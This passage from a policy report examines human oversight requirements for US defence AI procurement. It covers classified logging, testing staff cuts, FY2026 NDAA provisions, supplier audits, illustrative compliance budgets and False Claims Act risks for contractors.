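A more complete log may be open to fewer people, because entries take on the classification of the data they record. If the Air Force tool records an intercepted call, for example, the engineer best able to explain the error may not be cleared to read the entry. The contractor can split the log, keeping the inputs and a record of the screen on the classified network. The case number, software version, times and outcome can go in a separate part that uncleared staff can read, if the security officer agrees that these reveal nothing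 sensitive. An uncleared engineer could then see that version 4.2 linked a phone to a truck and that the analyst removed the link after 70 seconds, but would still need a cleared colleague to find out why.

Limits on keeping data are harder to reconcile with logging. If an agency must delete a message about an American after a set period, a log that keeps a copy for longer would break the limit. The log can store a reference and a digital fingerprint instead. The fingerprint can show that nobody altered the message while it existed, but once the agency deletes the message, nobody can replay the decision in full. The program office should specify in the contract how long to keep each record and who can suspend deletion, where the law allows, when an investigation starts.

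### Who reviews the evidence

A contractor can make the file easier for a reviewer to judge by arranging it as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence. The claim "an operator can stop the munition" would be linked to the requirement, the 299 trials, the software version, the radio conditions and a list of what nobody tested. A good reviewer will look hardest at whether the evidence supports the claim, because the trials may have used an earlier version of the software, or operators who knew that a bus was coming.

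The department now has fewer people for testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to be cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and its contractor support to end within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He projected in his memo that this would save $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered.

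The office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list in 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its remaining staff said that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the military departments could use a faster acquisition route, the "middle tier", to avoid some operational tests. Losing colleagues may have influenced their views, but these staff also read the test plans. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight, but noted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

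Outsiders will also see less of the test results. The Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

An overstretched reviewer may approve a contractor's work more quickly, but a weak test leaves the contractor exposed later. If the munition hits a bus two years after fielding, the contractor's own file may be the best surviving record of what the tests covered.

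### What the fiscal 2026 act adds

Congress ordered new standards in three sections of the fiscal 2026 defence act. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security and governance within 180 days (by 16 June 2026). It also required a report to Congress by 31 August on current practice, gaps and commercial tools for protecting AI while it runs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A bidder should ask whether the policy exists yet and which parts the program office will put in the contract.

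Section 1513 is aimed more directly at companies. The department must write a security framework covering insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and then amend its acquisition rules, "or take other similar action", to apply it to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Greenberg Traurig estimates that such rule changes can take two to four years or longer. Officials must also weigh security against the drawbacks of delay. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect them to favour speed because of the statement in Hegseth's January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The framework is also supposed to build on the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, whose second phase the Pentagon suspended on 13 July.

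Section 1533 comes closest to testing human oversight. It creates a team to write a standard assessment framework covering performance standards, test procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing are excluded. This definition would cover a benefits chatbot with thousands of users but not a targeting tool with forty analysts. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most consequential systems may have very few users. Congress would do better to add a criterion based on the harm a system could cause.

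The intelligence agencies must also track and evaluate the performance of their AI, and section 6603 sets testing standards for publicly available models they run in classified environments.

### What outside audits can show

Some of the companies that supply models to the department will soon have outside auditors. Under a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

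An audit of a model supplier's internal controls could show that the supplier tests models before release, records changes, restricts access to the trained model and acts on fault reports. Prime contractors can rarely inspect their model suppliers themselves, so such an audit would be useful to them. It would also support some claims in an assurance case, such as that the supplier cannot change a model without leaving a record.

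An audit of the company that made the model would show very little about a finished defence product, because the approval step, the screen and the stop command usually come from an integrator that has signed no accord. The product may also use an older or specially trained version of the model. An auditor without clearance could not examine classified uses, and no review of a company's procedures can establish whether a tired analyst notices that the phone's position is accurate only to 300 metres. The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, so a program office should ask what the auditor examined, which model versions the audit covered and whether the full findings are available. The integrator still has to run its own trials with the exact version it delivers.

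## What compliance costs and what failure costs

No official figure appears to exist for the cost of human oversight in defence AI. Program offices buy approval screens, logs and operator trials as parts of larger products, and nobody publishes separate prices for them, so bidders have to estimate the cost from the work required. The nearest published comparison is the cost of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors.

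### The parts of the bill and who pays them

| Work | When the contractor pays for it | Usual way to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | Before the bid, and when the rules change | Overhead, spread across all contracts |
| Approval screens, stop functions and logs | Mostly once, with yearly maintenance | Charged to the contract, or included in the product's price |
| Operator trials | Before acceptance | Charged to the contract |
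| Documents | Once, with updates for each version | Charged to the contract if it lists them as deliverables |
| Cleared staff | Every year | Mostly overhead |
| Supplier checks | Before the bid, and for each new supplier | Mostly overhead |
| Retesting | After each model change | Charged to the contract if the parties priced it |

The type of contract determines who bears the risk of a wrong estimate. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, provided the contract permits them and the contractor documents them. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor has to include those costs in its bid, as CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* explains. A fixed-price bidder that expects one model change a year and gets four will itself pay for the three extra rounds of retesting.

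A company new to defence work also has to spend money before it has a contract to charge it to. For example, the government pays for background investigations, but the company pays the salaries of staff waiting for clearance.

Requirements added after the award are a common source of loss. The contractor can usually ask for more money if the contracting officer orders a second approval step, but it may never recover the cost if a program manager only suggested the step.

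### What auditors and industry have reported

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and 44 related contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Officials told GAO that AI-related costs were hard to understand, and some had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate proposals, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so an office buying a decision log may not know what another office paid for one. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common these problems are. But they suggest that a bidder should itemise its oversight work and explain the hours, since the contracting officer may have nothing to compare the price with.

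Industry comments on GSA's AI clause show where some of the costs arise, though not how large they are. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that firms using another company's language model cannot make the developer reveal as much about the model's intermediate steps as the June draft required. Contractors would also have had to certify, within 30 days of award, whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules, information that developers typically do not give their customers. The coalition asked for a safe harbour for contractors whose suppliers refuse to cooperate. Without one, a contractor might be liable for lacking information it had spent weeks requesting.

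### The cybersecurity comparison

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 2 covers 110 security requirements. Depending on the contract, a company assesses itself or hires an outside assessor. The Defense Department published its cost estimates for small firms in the Federal Register (2024). The Small Business Administration, another federal agency, published much higher estimates on the day the department suspended the program's second phase (SBA, 2026).

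| | Defense Department | Small Business Administration |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | $34,277 | about $388,600 |
| Outside assessment | $101,752 | about $593,800 |
| What the figure covers | Preparing for the assessment, taking part and reporting the result | Total compliance costs |

Most of the gap probably comes from the cost of the security measures themselves. The department left them out because contracts have required them since 2017, and it assumed that companies already had them. That assumption was optimistic, since CSIS notes that the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. The department's figure is therefore a fair estimate of what certification adds, while the SBA's is closer to what a firm starting with a weak network would pay.

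In the SBA's estimates, moving from self-assessment to an outside assessor adds about $205,000, compared with about $67,000 in the department's. The SBA's news release gives no breakdown to explain the difference. The SBA had pressed for changes to the program on behalf of small firms.

Of the department's $101,752 figure, the outside assessor receives $31,234, less than a third, and most of the rest pays for the company's own managers and consultants to gather evidence and answer questions. Preparation would probably also account for most of the cost of an autonomy review, since the senior officials charge no fee but need a large file. The dollar amounts can't be applied to oversight work, because CMMC applies a fixed list of requirements to a company's network and its certificates last three years, while oversight work differs for each product and may need repeating whenever the model changes.

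Despite the suspension, contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government carries out some checks of its own. By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Two illustrative budgets

The budgets below are illustrations. The hours are invented, and the hourly rates are rounded from the department's CMMC analysis: $86 for staff specialists, $190 for senior staff and $260 for outside specialists. Good AI engineers and law firms may charge much more. The other assumptions are:

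- Both contracts last three years. The small firm has 40 employees and a $6 million subcontract to supply the recognition model and review screen for the hypothetical Air Force targeting tool. The large prime has a $300 million contract for the loitering munition that searches for its own targets.
- The government provides operators and test ranges free of charge.
- The model does not change in the first year. It changes twice in each later year, and each retest takes half as many hours as the first trials.
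- Both companies already have secure premises and meet the cybersecurity rules.
- The budgets leave out inflation, profit and live flights.

**Small firm (illustration)**

| Work | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | 80 outside hours: $20,800 | 20 outside hours: $5,200 |
| Screens, stop functions and logs | 1,200 senior hours: $228,000 | 200 senior hours: $38,000 |
| Operator trials | 300 senior and 80 outside hours: $77,800 | Included in retesting |
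| Documents | 400 staff hours: $34,400 | 100 staff hours: $8,600 |
| Half-time security officer | 1,000 staff hours: $86,000 | 1,000 staff hours: $86,000 |
| Supplier checks | 60 senior hours: $11,400 | 30 senior hours: $5,700 |
| Retesting | None | 300 senior and 80 outside hours: $77,800 |
| **Total** | **$458,400** | **$221,300** |

**Large prime contractor (illustration)**

| Work | First year | Each later year |
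|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | 600 senior and 200 outside hours: $166,000 | 200 senior hours: $38,000 |
| Screens, stop functions and logs | 12,000 senior hours: $2,280,000 | 2,000 senior hours: $380,000 |
| Operator trials | 4,000 senior and 1,000 outside hours: $1,020,000 | Included in retesting |
| Documents | 6,000 staff hours: $516,000 | 1,500 staff hours: $129,000 |
| Two security officers | 4,000 staff hours: $344,000 | 4,000 staff hours: $344,000 |
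| Supplier checks | 800 senior hours: $152,000 | 400 senior hours: $76,000 |
| Retesting | None | 4,000 senior and 1,000 outside hours: $1,020,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,478,000** | **$1,987,000** |

Over three years the small firm spends $901,000, or 15 per cent of its contract, and the prime spends about $8.5 million, or 2.8 per cent. Those percentages depend entirely on the invented hours and contract values. The finding that the small firm spends a larger share is more reliable, because a contract one-fiftieth the size still needs a legal analysis, a stop function and someone in charge of security.

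The small firm's costs depend heavily on how often the model changes. If it changed every month, retesting would cost $466,800 a year instead of $77,800, and the firm's total for each year after the first would rise to $610,300. A contract term that fixes the model version for six months could therefore save the firm more than any cut in paperwork. The largest item missing from the prime's estimate is live flights. Losing a hundred munitions in testing, at an assumed $50,000 each, would cost more than all its other first-year expenses combined.

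Not all of this spending is extra. A company would want good logs anyway to find faults in its own systems, and it could sell the same review screen to other customers.

### Rejection, delay, termination and suspension

After most oversight failures, the contractor has to spend time redoing work but does not pay a penalty. If the government refuses delivery because operators could not use the stop function, a contractor with a fixed-price contract normally corrects the fault at its own expense. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government usually pays for the correction but adds no fee.

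A failed or delayed senior review can cost more, because the contractor still has to pay its engineers while they wait. Twenty senior engineers waiting three months, at 480 hours each and $190 an hour, would cost $1.8 million. If the contractor has other work, it can reduce this cost by reassigning them, which is easier for a large company.

After a termination for convenience, including one that follows from NSPM-11, the contractor can normally recover the cost of work already done and a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit it expected on the rest. After a termination for default, it may have to pay the government's extra cost of buying the product elsewhere. Under GSA's March draft clause, a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the "unbiased AI" principles could also have owed reasonable decommissioning costs, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026).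 It is unclear whether the final clause kept that term.

Suspension is rarer and much worse, since it generally stops a company from winning new work from any federal agency. Officials can suspend a company while they investigate suspected fraud, and can then debar it, usually for up to three years. They may also suspend a company if its leaders knowingly fail to report credible evidence of certain violations, including violations of the False Claims Act. A firm with several commercial customers might survive the loss of federal work, but one that sells only to the Air Force probably would not.

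### False statements about oversight

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The company owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, which was at least $14,308 at the 2025 rates. A subcontractor can be liable for a false statement that the prime contractor passes on. The act covers federal money generally, so it also applies to "other transaction" agreements.

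There seems to be no public False Claims Act case about human oversight of military AI. The closest precedents concern cybersecurity. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle one such case. The company had reported a security score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was minus 142, but it did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. Any supplier that gives the government a favourable test result and later learns that the result was wrong could face a similar claim if it delays the correction.

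Insiders often bring these cases, because a successful whistleblower receives a share of the money. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity, who received $2.61 million. An engineer who knows that an approval step does not work could bring a similar case.

Regulators have already acted on a false statement about people's role in an AI product, though under securities law. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, which sells AI that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by saying that its product eliminated human order-taking. People had helped with the vast majority of orders. A defence supplier is more likely to overstate human involvement than to understate it.

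Suppose the supplier of the Air Force tool certifies that an officer approves every nomination, but its managers know that the software approves any request left unanswered for 30 seconds. The supplier sends 24 monthly invoices of $100,000. If a court found that the missing approval step reduced the tool's value by 10 per cent, the government's loss would be $240,000. Tripling that loss and adding the minimum penalty for each invoice would bring the total to about $1.06 million. If the court found the tool worthless without the step, the total would be about $7.5 million.

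The false statement must also be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing about a violation, this is strong evidence that the violation was not material. Telling the program office about the 30-second rule before it accepts the software is therefore good practice and also helps protect the contractor. Vague promises carry a different risk, because under *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), courts look at what the company believed at the time. If its managers thought that "human oversight" required a real approval step, its lawyers cannot defend it later by arguing that the phrase could be read more loosely.

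A company's safest statement is one it can prove from its own records. Many contractors may not be good at this. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys of defence suppliers, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, in which firms were more confident about their cybersecurity than their evidence justified. Both companies sell compliance products or services, so they benefit from that finding. But the same gap between confidence and evidence got MORSECORP into trouble.

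### Whether strict rules or unclear ones do more harm

Small firms have a good case that compliance rules can shut them out. The SBA expected the suspended phase of CMMC to affect more than 120,000 small businesses, with only about 100 approved assessors to serve them. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the requirements were creating "prohibitive compliance costs", according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The department received more than 1,100 responses during its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). People with complaints are more likely to respond, so this is weak evidence about contractors in general.

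The department answered in 2024 that stolen information does the same damage whatever the size of the company that lost it. The argument applies equally to oversight. If an operator notices a bus too late, the result is just as disastrous when a firm with 40 employees designed the screen.

Others attribute compliance costs more to uncertainty about which requirements will apply than to how strict they are. CSIS found that prime contractors were imposing CMMC Level 2 on small suppliers that did not handle sensitive information, because the primes could not rule out sharing such information with them later. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement feared that contracting officers would likewise insert GSA's clause as a precaution. During the CMMC rulemaking, one commenter reported that companies had put off meeting the security standards until they knew which level would apply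 to them. In a separate submission to the department, the Coalition (2026) argued that having several federal standards for the same type of information also raises costs, especially for small firms.

None of this proves that unclear rules cost more than strict ones, and nobody appears to have measured the difference. CMMC is partly a counterexample. Its 110 requirements were written down years in advance, which made the cost more predictable, but small firms still found them too expensive.

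For human oversight, though, uncertainty is probably the larger problem now. There are few binding requirements, and many of the documents that should explain them are missing or secret. According to Ward & Berry, a program manager told both to field AI faster and to test it more has no formula for dividing a fixed budget between the two. A bidder that cannot tell which the manager will favor has to price for the stricter possibility, and may lose to a rival that priced for the looser one. A large company can ask the former officials it employs or absorb the loss from a bad guess, but a small one may decide not to bid.

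The government could reduce both costs without lowering the standard. If it published its test methods and accepted the same evidence across programs, a small firm would not have to pay for similar trials twice. Access to a government test range would also help. CSIS proposes ten-year loans for cybersecurity compliance and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover it. Similar loans or grants could pay for a new supplier's first operator trials, which it may need before it has any defence income.
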